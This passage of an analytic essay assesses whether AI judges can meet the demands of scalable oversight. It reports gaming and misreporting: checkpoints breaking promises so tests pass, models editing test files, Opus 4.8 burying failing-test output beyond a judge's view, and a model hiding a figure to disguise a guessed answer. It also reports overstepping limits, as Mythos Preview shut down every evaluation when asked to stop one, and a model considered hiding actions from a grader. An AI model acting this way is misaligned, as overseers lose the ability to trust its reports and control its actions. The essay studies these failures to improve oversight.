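If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not produce a gap by copying an example.

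The documents have to include both the grader and OpenAI's leadership because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers taught a model that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. The model had learned to please leadership, and it concluded that leadership would want to obey the law. With only one party in the documents, the researchers could not tell whom the model was trying to please. Giving the grader and leadership opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

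To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. When the grader was pitted against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader and training had only weakly shifted its loyalty to users. That is plausible, but it leaves the method less well validated for detecting loyalty to users.

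### Promises kept and broken by o3 checkpoints

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and the fictional EU law. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the o3 run, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

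The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its programming task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise.

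| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

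In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word. It then made the promise and used the tool anyway.

Some of the fall to 9% may have come from the documents' subject, since both sets discussed honesty at length and made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often. This shared effect cannot easily explain why the gap between the copies was so much larger for the late checkpoint. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. But the honesty experiments compared only two checkpoints and set the grader only against leadership, so they lack the check that makes the style results convincing.

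### Models trained to cheat on tests

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on programming tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues measured the models' choice between comprehensions and for-loops on short Python tasks and averaged the gap over the grader's three opponents. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15.

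The documents did not mention editing test files, which is unrelated to a preference for comprehensions. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change its programming style to suit a grader. The result suggests that at least the gpt-oss model learned something broader, although a model can also learn to cheat by habit without thinking about a grader. Redwood had independently noticed that the gpt-oss model reasoned about reward more explicitly than the Kimi model did.

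The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released to the public, shows that the tendency is not confined to unreleased checkpoints without safety training.

### Caveats and a failed replication

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their method, which plants facts in a model through fine-tuning, took many attempts to get right. Models often recalled the planted facts when asked directly but failed to apply them during a task. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, there may be none, or the fine-tuning may not have worked. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

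Small differences between the two parties' documents could make one party more persuasive. This would distort the size of a gap, but not its growth from one checkpoint to the next, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents. The comparison also covers only the parties the researchers chose. A model might give more weight to something they left out, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking. It does not refute the o3 result, because Olmo's training may have differed in ways that matter and a null result is ambiguous with this method.

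Researchers also disagree about how far the idea explains serious misbehaviour. Meinke applies it to an incident in which AI models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. Schoen, another co-author of the study, is more cautious because the models in the study were almost certainly not trained alongside other agents, whereas newer models presumably are. Schoen thinks it is especially important to understand the cases in the incident where the models did not act like simple reward-seekers.

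### What carries over to language-model judges

None of these experiments measured reward-seeking in a policy before and after training against a language-model judge. Redwood's models trained on unit tests, and the fictional grader in the documents scored code in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The figures of 87% and 86 points therefore do not measure how much reward-seeking results from AI feedback.

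Training with a language-model judge could produce less of this behavior, because programming tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader will check, while a request for an essay contains few. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to depend on context, so a model might reason about graders when programming and follow ordinary habits in conversation. Alternatively, a model trained on human or AI preferences might be most alert to approval in conversation.

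The reasoning behind the measurement does carry over, because it does not depend on the type of grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from a closer setting, an earlier experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to teach a model what reward models prefer. The model then behaved in line with those preferences, including in ways the documents had not covered.

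In control runs by Lyu and colleagues, policies did not exploit patterns that they almost never wrote. Reward-seeking would weaken this protection, because a policy could deliberately write a pattern it had never used if it inferred that the judge would like it. For example, it might have read that language-model judges tend to favour headings and bullet points.

Replacing the judge would also help less, because a policy that has learned to work out what its judge rewards can do the same with the new one. A policy that has learned only one judge's flaw loses its advantage when that flaw is gone. Both points are inferences, since the experiments on judges did not test what their policies had learned about the judges.

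### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for a related property, grader awareness, in its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the company's 2026 system cards (reports published with new models), early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and tailored their answers accordingly. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while working, and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

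Anthropic used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, and found that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks with an exploitable grader differently from tasks without one. The difference grew during training. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

Suppressing the representation had modest effects, which Anthropic's card for Fable 5 describes as mainly superficial, such as fewer habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. It caused no flagrant increase in misaligned behaviour. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in training, and most of the time it seemed to reflect a passive expectation of grading.

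In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, the Apollo and OpenAI researchers treat Anthropic's results as consistent with their own but not as measurements of reward-seeking. A model can notice that its answer will be graded and still do what the user wants.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026) notes research suggesting that reward hacking could generalize to deception, autonomous cyberattacks, research sabotage and help with prohibited activities. One possible explanation is that each rewarded exploit teaches the model to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. The Redwood models fit this explanation, since learning to edit test files also made them more responsive to a grader's preferences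 in programming style.

Such generalization may depend on how the model understands the exploit. With inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so using it no longer means defying them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalization.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

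A trait can spread in training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions could also have a second trait. That trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. If no action had the trait, it could not spread. Reasoning about the grader could spread in the same way. If answers that begin with such reasoning pass 60% of the time and other answers pass 50%, training will reinforce the reasoning along with the better answers.

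*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Reward-seeking can work across many environments (kinds of task with their own graders), whereas a narrow trick may work in only one.

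As a simplified example, suppose a strategy spreads once it has been rewarded 500 times, roughly the number Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggest. Each environment has a trick that works only there and appears in 1% of answers. Reward-seeking works in every environment but appears in only 0.01% of answers.

| Number of environments | Answers needed for each narrow trick to spread | Answers needed for reward-seeking to spread |
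|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5 million |
| 100 | 5 million | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 5 million |

With one environment, a trick specific to that environment spreads long before reward-seeking does. With 1,000 environments, each trick gets only a thousandth of the practice, while reward-seeking is reinforced whenever it earns reward in any of them. If training across the 1,000 environments stops after 10 million answers, only reward-seeking has spread.

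The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more detailed but behaves similarly. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. In the example above, that factor is ten.

The argument applies to any strategy that works in many environments, so varied training should also strengthen honest ones such as arithmetic and careful reading. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest work only where graders reward something other than what developers intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several simple motivations that would earn high reward, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The o3 results do not test the hypothesis, because Højmark and colleagues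 followed a single run rather than comparing runs with more and less varied training.

If the hypothesis is right, it complicates an obvious defence against biased judges, which is to train with many different judges and rubrics. This variety makes each flaw less useful to exploit, because a trick that works on one judge may fail on the next. But it also gives the policy more practice at working out what the current judge rewards, a skill that helps with all of them.

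## Whether commercial AI feedback meets the demands of scalable oversight

The three main proposals for scalable oversight are debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. All date from 2018, four years before Constitutional AI, and all make the overseer a person who gets help from AI. To take that person's place, a commercial judge has to meet the proposals' demands on an overseer. Some of these demands are explicit in the proposals, while others follow from the way developers now use judges.

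### Checking work the overseer could not do

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls for supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its overseers don't or is trying to mislead them. An overseer in that position has to check work it could not have produced.

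Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that scalable oversight is possible because checking a task is often easier than doing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take extremely long, but anyone can quickly confirm that a given trip does so. They make an exception for tasks with only a few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, where a bare answer is no easier to check than to produce. Asking for an explanation makes checking easier again, because a reader can follow the steps.

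The mathematics experiments come close to this exception. A judge that sees only the answer 31 has to solve the problem to know whether it is right. A written solution helps only if the judge checks each step, and Zhou found that judges tend to rate how plausible a solution looks. Small judges may therefore do better on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Debate extends what a weak judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. Her opponent, Bob, asks her how many there are up to 512. If she correctly says 97, she is committed to 76 in the upper half, which has only 75. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. Each split leaves at least one false claim, and after ten splits the dispute concerns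 a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and test whether that number is prime.

This works because Alice cannot change which numbers are prime. Irving and colleagues write that debate fails if the facts shown to the judge can be lies. In their experiment, two agents tried to persuade a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Competition between the agents raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and neither agent could fake a pixel. A language-model judge often lacks such protection. The policy in the Meta study invented a platform rule, and gpt-oss-120b treated the rule as fact. One can infer from the proposal and the experiment together that an overseer also needs access to evidence that the policy did not write.

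### Keeping up with the model

In iterated amplification, the overseer improves as the model does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of the current model. Together, the person and the copies can answer slightly harder questions than one copy can alone. The model learns to imitate their joint answers, so the person has more capable copies to work with in the next round.

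One test task was to find where an item ends up after the same reshuffling of 64 items is applied many times. A model that can follow eight reshuffles can help with 16 by following eight, then eight more from the new position. On five tasks of this general type, the model learned this way almost as fast as it did from the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. A hand-written program split up the questions, so the experiment does not show that people could split up messy real work this way.

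Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, uses each generation of models to help people evaluate the next. To judge a novel, for instance, a person might rely on one assistant's summary of the plot and another's account of how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues warn that this division must cover every quality of the work, because the new model may worsen any quality it leaves out. Something similar happened with the medical rubrics that gave little weight to errors and unwanted content.

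They also leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one generation to the next. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each round of training adds errors in 2% of verdicts and passes on a fraction r of the errors from the round before:

errors in the next round = r × errors in this round + 2%

If r is 0.5, errors level off at 4%. If r is 1.5, they grow from 2% in the first round to 26% in the fifth. Leike and colleagues suggest ways to reduce errors, such as combining several models or training some of them to look for mistakes, but they do not claim to know whether these would be enough.

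### Getting it right without an answer key

Christiano and colleagues developed their method for tasks where no program or person can supply the right answer, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. Such a method is hard to test because nobody can mark the results. Bowman and colleagues therefore use sandwiching, an idea from Ajeya Cotra. They choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who mark the results only at the end.

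The eventual goal is a method that works on the first attempt, without correction from the experts. Researchers may fail many times while developing it, but once a model surpasses every expert, nobody will be able to catch a failure.

In their small trial, two groups of five people answered 100 questions each, either from specialist exams or about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. With help from an unreliable chatbot, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The analysis left out one person from each group who had beaten the chatbot unaided. The trial shows that people can get good answers from an unreliable model, but it did not test a model being trained to win their approval.

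| Demand on the overseer | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on work it could not produce | Leike and colleagues; Bowman and colleagues | Stated |
| No answer key or expert correction | Christiano and colleagues; Bowman and colleagues | Stated |
| Reliability when the model tries to mislead it | Bowman and colleagues | Stated |
| Improvement alongside the model | Christiano and colleagues | Built into the method |
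| Little or no extra cost compared with other training | Leike and colleagues | Stated |
| Errors that do not grow over generations | Leike and colleagues | Inferred from a question they leave open |
| A frozen judge that withstands a policy trained against it | None of the proposals | Inferred from current use |

In the experiments, judges failed most clearly on the last demand, which the original authors tried to avoid. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher rewards while its real game score collapsed. They recommend that people keep correcting the reward model during training. Irving and colleagues write that debate is not designed to solve robustness problems and will need other methods alongside it.

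The proposals allow models to stand in for human judges because human time is expensive. But Irving and colleagues would train the stand-in on human verdicts and check it by showing the same debates to people. Christiano and colleagues keep updating theirs throughout training because the answers it handles keep changing. A developer who prompts an existing model and leaves it frozen omits both safeguards.

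Irving and colleagues consider it acceptable for debate to end in an honest admission of ignorance, but they think a successful lie could be disastrous. The judges in most of the training experiments had to return a score or a verdict for every answer, so they could not decline to reward work they were unable to assess.

### From Constitutional AI to Claude Opus 5

Constitutional AI changed people's role in training from comparing answers to writing principles. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to have a similar role in future, designing the rules of a debate, auditing the results and revising the rules. But in 2022 the model chose between chatbot replies that people could mostly have compared themselves. The method showed that AI labels could replace human ones at low cost, but this does not show that it can supervise work beyond human ability.

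In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among the techniques it used after pretraining. In the card's general account of training, Anthropic does not describe the judges or state which tasks they scored, how long the policy trained against them, or how much of the reward came from models.

Later descriptions are even less specific. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions only post-training and fine-tuning meant to align the model with its constitution. The equivalent section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is much the same. Anthropic may have shortened the description without dropping AI feedback. All three cards mention paid workers who choose between answers, so people still supply some of the judgments.

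The evidence about other companies is more indirect. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who work at Google DeepMind, write that model judgments are likely to become increasingly important in training leading models, but this is a forecast and does not describe how Google trains Gemini. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a paper from a developer of open models, discusses how susceptible its reward models were to hacking. Other researchers have used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a judge in several experiments, but this is not evidence about the judges OpenAI itself trains against. Anthropic's safeguards therefore cannot be assumed to represent the whole industry.

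### How Anthropic looks for exploitation

Anthropic's main published safeguard is to review what its models do during training. For Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, which Claude Opus 4.7 summarized and rated by how surprising or worrying they were. Researchers read summaries and some of the transcripts. In roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what a grader would reward, which departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, because of what it assumed about the grader.

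The review of Opus 5 covered about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. Claude models read about 400 of these in full, and a person examined the notable claims. The clearest problem was overconfidence. In one episode, the model had to solve a puzzle about folding a patterned sheet into a cube. It privately guessed that the usual answer to such puzzles was B, then told the user that B was the only option consistent with the directions of the lines, though it had not checked this.

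A judge that sees only the final text could easily reward this answer, especially if B is correct. But Anthropic does not state whether the grader in that episode was a model or a program, or whether it rewarded the answer. The review shows that questionable behaviour occurs in commercial training, without showing how much of it comes from AI feedback.

Anthropic has also tested whether its models judge work more leniently when they believe a Claude model wrote it. It gave each model transcripts from a smaller model and attributed them either to Claude or to another company's model. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias, while Opus 4.7 had shown a small one. The test deliberately excludes the effect of a judge recognizing its own style, but in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges favoured their own answers without being told who wrote them.

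These reviews share a weakness because Claude models do much of the checking on other Claude models. If models from one family miss the same errors, a reviewer may repeat the original judge's mistakes. Anthropic warned that its evaluations increasingly depend on its own models. It had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6, sometimes under time pressure, and noted that a misaligned model could influence such software. It did not think this had been a significant risk for Opus 4.6.

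The reviewers can still give useful criticism. Before publishing its assessment of Opus 4.8, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would have been desirable.

### A judge with a limited view

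An incident with Opus 4.8 during internal use, outside training, shows how a capable model can deliberately defeat a judge. The judge read the last 400 kilobytes of the model's transcript and told it to continue if there was evidence of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the program that produced these messages and concluded that the judge was wrong to reject its work, because some of the failing tests were poor measures of the work's quality. It decided to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough output from passing tests to push the earlier failures out of the section the judge read.

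Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. A more intelligent judge would not necessarily have prevented this one, because the policy controlled what the judge could see. A developer could instead give the judge the results directly from the testing software. The pixels provided the same protection in the debate experiment.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview bears on the demand for success at the first attempt. Before it allowed employees to use the model as an agent on internal systems, the company spent 24 hours testing it for signs of misalignment. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after those tests, when the company monitored employees' use of early versions. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful.

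Anthropic changed the training several times in response and considers the final model greatly improved. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but it depends on developers noticing failures and correcting them afterwards. Bowman and colleagues want oversight that will still work when developers can no longer do this.

### Why widespread use proves little

Should the success of products trained with AI feedback count as evidence that the judges are good overseers? An argument against this, with no particular proponent, is that a product needs much less from a judge than scalable oversight does. A flawed judge can be very useful if training stops in time, and the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their reward models shows how useful. Let d* be the distance from the starting point at which true quality peaks. Putting half and double that distance into their formula gives

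gain at half the distance = ½ (1 + ln 2) × peak gain ≈ 85% of the peak

gain at double the distance = 2 (1 − ln 2) × peak gain ≈ 61% of the peak

A company that stopped training halfway to the point where model quality peaks would get most of the benefit and might never see the decline that follows. Even a company that went twice as far as the peak would still have a better model than it started with. A company can therefore have a successful product even if its judge would fail under further training.

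This argument is weak where it assumes that commercial runs are short enough. Anthropic's training of Opus 5 involved thousands of environments, and the company has not published how far any policy moved while training against a judge. The argument also depends on the developer knowing roughly when to stop. Tests and benchmarks can provide a warning for software, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a developer cannot identify the best stopping point for work that nobody can check. Commercial success therefore provides the least evidence about judges on the tasks for which scalable oversight is meant.

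Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit any fixed judge unless something else in the training prevents it. If they are right, a judge's good record so far shows only that nobody has yet optimized hard enough against it. Their experiments were limited to one kind of policy, competition mathematics, and mostly one judge.

Companies can replace a judge between models, change its prompt, or add examples of answers it wrongly rated highly. Leike and colleagues recommend something close to this. But a developer can correct only the flaws that somebody notices, and when Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, their policy soon found another. Updating a judge probably helps most when the policy's exploits are crude, such as empty replies, and least when its errors look like good work.

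Debate might supply what training is missing, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton require that the solver and the critic both try as hard as they can to win. If a model were already misaligned, its two roles could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate training has to begin while the model can still be trusted not to collude. A good product record might not reveal that it was too late to start.

### The case for commercial judges

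Brown-Cohen and Kenton also make the best case for using judges at all, which is that nothing else can practically reward long or partly subjective work. Training with an imperfect judge may be much better than not training on such work.

A test of recent Claude models suggests that AI feedback does not inevitably teach models to hide their mistakes. Anthropic asked its models to summarize programming sessions that had partly failed, and Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, far less often than earlier models did. Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to any particular part of the training, so it could have come from human feedback, programs that check results, or better judges. Anthropic also notes that the test is relatively simple and that the sessions were shorter than many in which the problem occurs in practice.

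Another argument for optimism is that better judges are harder to exploit, so the problem should shrink as models improve. The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues support the first half of this claim. The second half depends on whether policies improve just as fast. With the overseer 400 Elo points behind, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 9% to 52%, depending on the oversight game. By the standard formula for Elo ratings, a chess player 400 points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

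1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11 ≈ 9%

In the least favourable game, the overseer did no better than an outmatched chess player. In the most favourable, it won about half the time, which is still far too unreliable for important decisions. Success depended on the kind of task as well as the gap, so a company could improve oversight by changing what the judge has to do.

For some of their products, companies can also use a judge that is more capable than the model being judged. When Anthropic audited Opus 4.8, one of the investigators was Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A company can do this for any model below its best, but it has no stronger model to judge its most capable one, for which scalable oversight matters most. Good results with mid-range products may therefore exaggerate how well the same methods would work at the frontier.

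### Comparing judges with people

It may also be unfair to hold model judges to a standard that people do not meet. Brown-Cohen and Kenton cite Wen and colleagues as showing that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. Irving and colleagues also worried about human judges, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If the realistic alternative to a flawed model judge is a flawed human rater, replacing the human with the model might do little harm.

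Leike and colleagues offer some support for a relative standard. They write that complete trust in a system is impossible and unnecessary, and that it is enough to be confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones. By this standard, AI feedback could succeed without being robust in absolute terms, provided that each generation was actually more aligned than the last.

The comparison with people supports using judges in products, but it does not show that judges can oversee stronger models. Wen and colleagues' finding is a reason to distrust human ratings of persuasive answers, but it does not make model ratings more accurate. It also makes human ratings a less reliable check on a judge, since the same answer might deceive both the human rater and the judge.

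Human raters differ in habits and knowledge, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. A company that uses a single model judge applies the same bias to every answer. It can mix judges from different developers, but Zhou found that judges from several model families often accept the same wrong answers.

### Errors that customers cannot see

The remaining argument for trusting commercial practice, again without a particular proponent, is that a model that has learned to fool its judge does worse work and loses customers, which gives the company a reason to fix the judge. This incentive probably works well for obvious failures, such as a coding assistant deleting the wrong files or delivering a program that crashes, because users will complain within hours.

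Customers exert much less pressure over errors that they rarely notice. Suppose one flaw in a judge causes 1% of a model's programs to crash, and users report every crash. Another flaw causes 5% of its research summaries to misstate a source, but readers catch only one misstatement in a hundred. Out of 10,000 programs and 10,000 summaries, the company receives

crashes: 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100 complaints

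misstated sources: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 complaints

The second flaw causes five times as many errors as the first but a twentieth as many complaints. A company that set its priorities by complaints would fix the first flaw and might never discover the second.

Anthropic found a small example of such an error while monitoring internal use of Opus 5. The model was answering a multiple-choice question about a company's working capital. It subtracted liabilities of $2,400 from assets of $5,700 and got $3,300, which was not among the options, so it tried to guess the answer key and chose $3,600. It left the $2,400 out of its explanation because, according to its reasoning, showing that figure would reveal the inconsistency. Someone who read only the final answer would have seen a short calculation that seemed sensible.

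Anthropic reports finding answers at least this misleading in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. It discovered this one by reading the model's reasoning, without a customer complaint. This supports the economic argument, since a company that cares about its reputation may look for hidden errors before anyone else finds them. But reading the reasoning works only when it reveals the deception. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a few episodes in which the model's internal activity indicated thoughts about a grader that its written reasoning did not mention. In one, the model was considering how to hide certain actions from the grader.

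Relying on customer satisfaction can also make hidden errors worse, because satisfaction is an imperfect measure of quality. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that a system trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. If customers prefer confident answers and seldom check them, a company that follows their ratings has little commercial reason to correct a judge that also scores confident answers higher.

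Competition also affects the budget for oversight. Leike and colleagues want aligned training to cost no more than other training, so that nobody has an incentive to do without it. Strong safeguards often cost more. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a reference standard needed verdicts from three expensive models, and DeepMind's debate training used half of each batch for the critic. A company under pressure to cut costs may accept a cheaper judge, especially if customers would struggle to see the resulting errors.

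### Testing a judge from a real training run

A company could adapt the sandwiching design to test whether its judge meets these demands. It would choose a field in which human experts still outperform its models, then train a policy against its usual judge without the experts' involvement. After training, the experts would mark a random sample of the final policy's answers, and the company would compare their marks with the judge's.

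To show with 95% confidence that a judge accepts fewer than 1% of bad answers, the experts would have to find about 300 bad answers and the judge would have to reject every one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If one answer in 20 is bad, the experts would have to mark about 6,000 answers, which would take three of them roughly a year at an hour per answer. That is expensive, but probably affordable for a company that sells a leading model.

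The answers have to come from the end of training, because a judge that does well on ordinary answers can do badly on those of a policy that has learned to get high scores from it. Besides the policy's final text, the experts would need its source material, such as the original accounts in the working-capital example or the cited papers for a research summary. None of the three Claude system cards gives the results of such a test in its account of how Anthropic trained the model.
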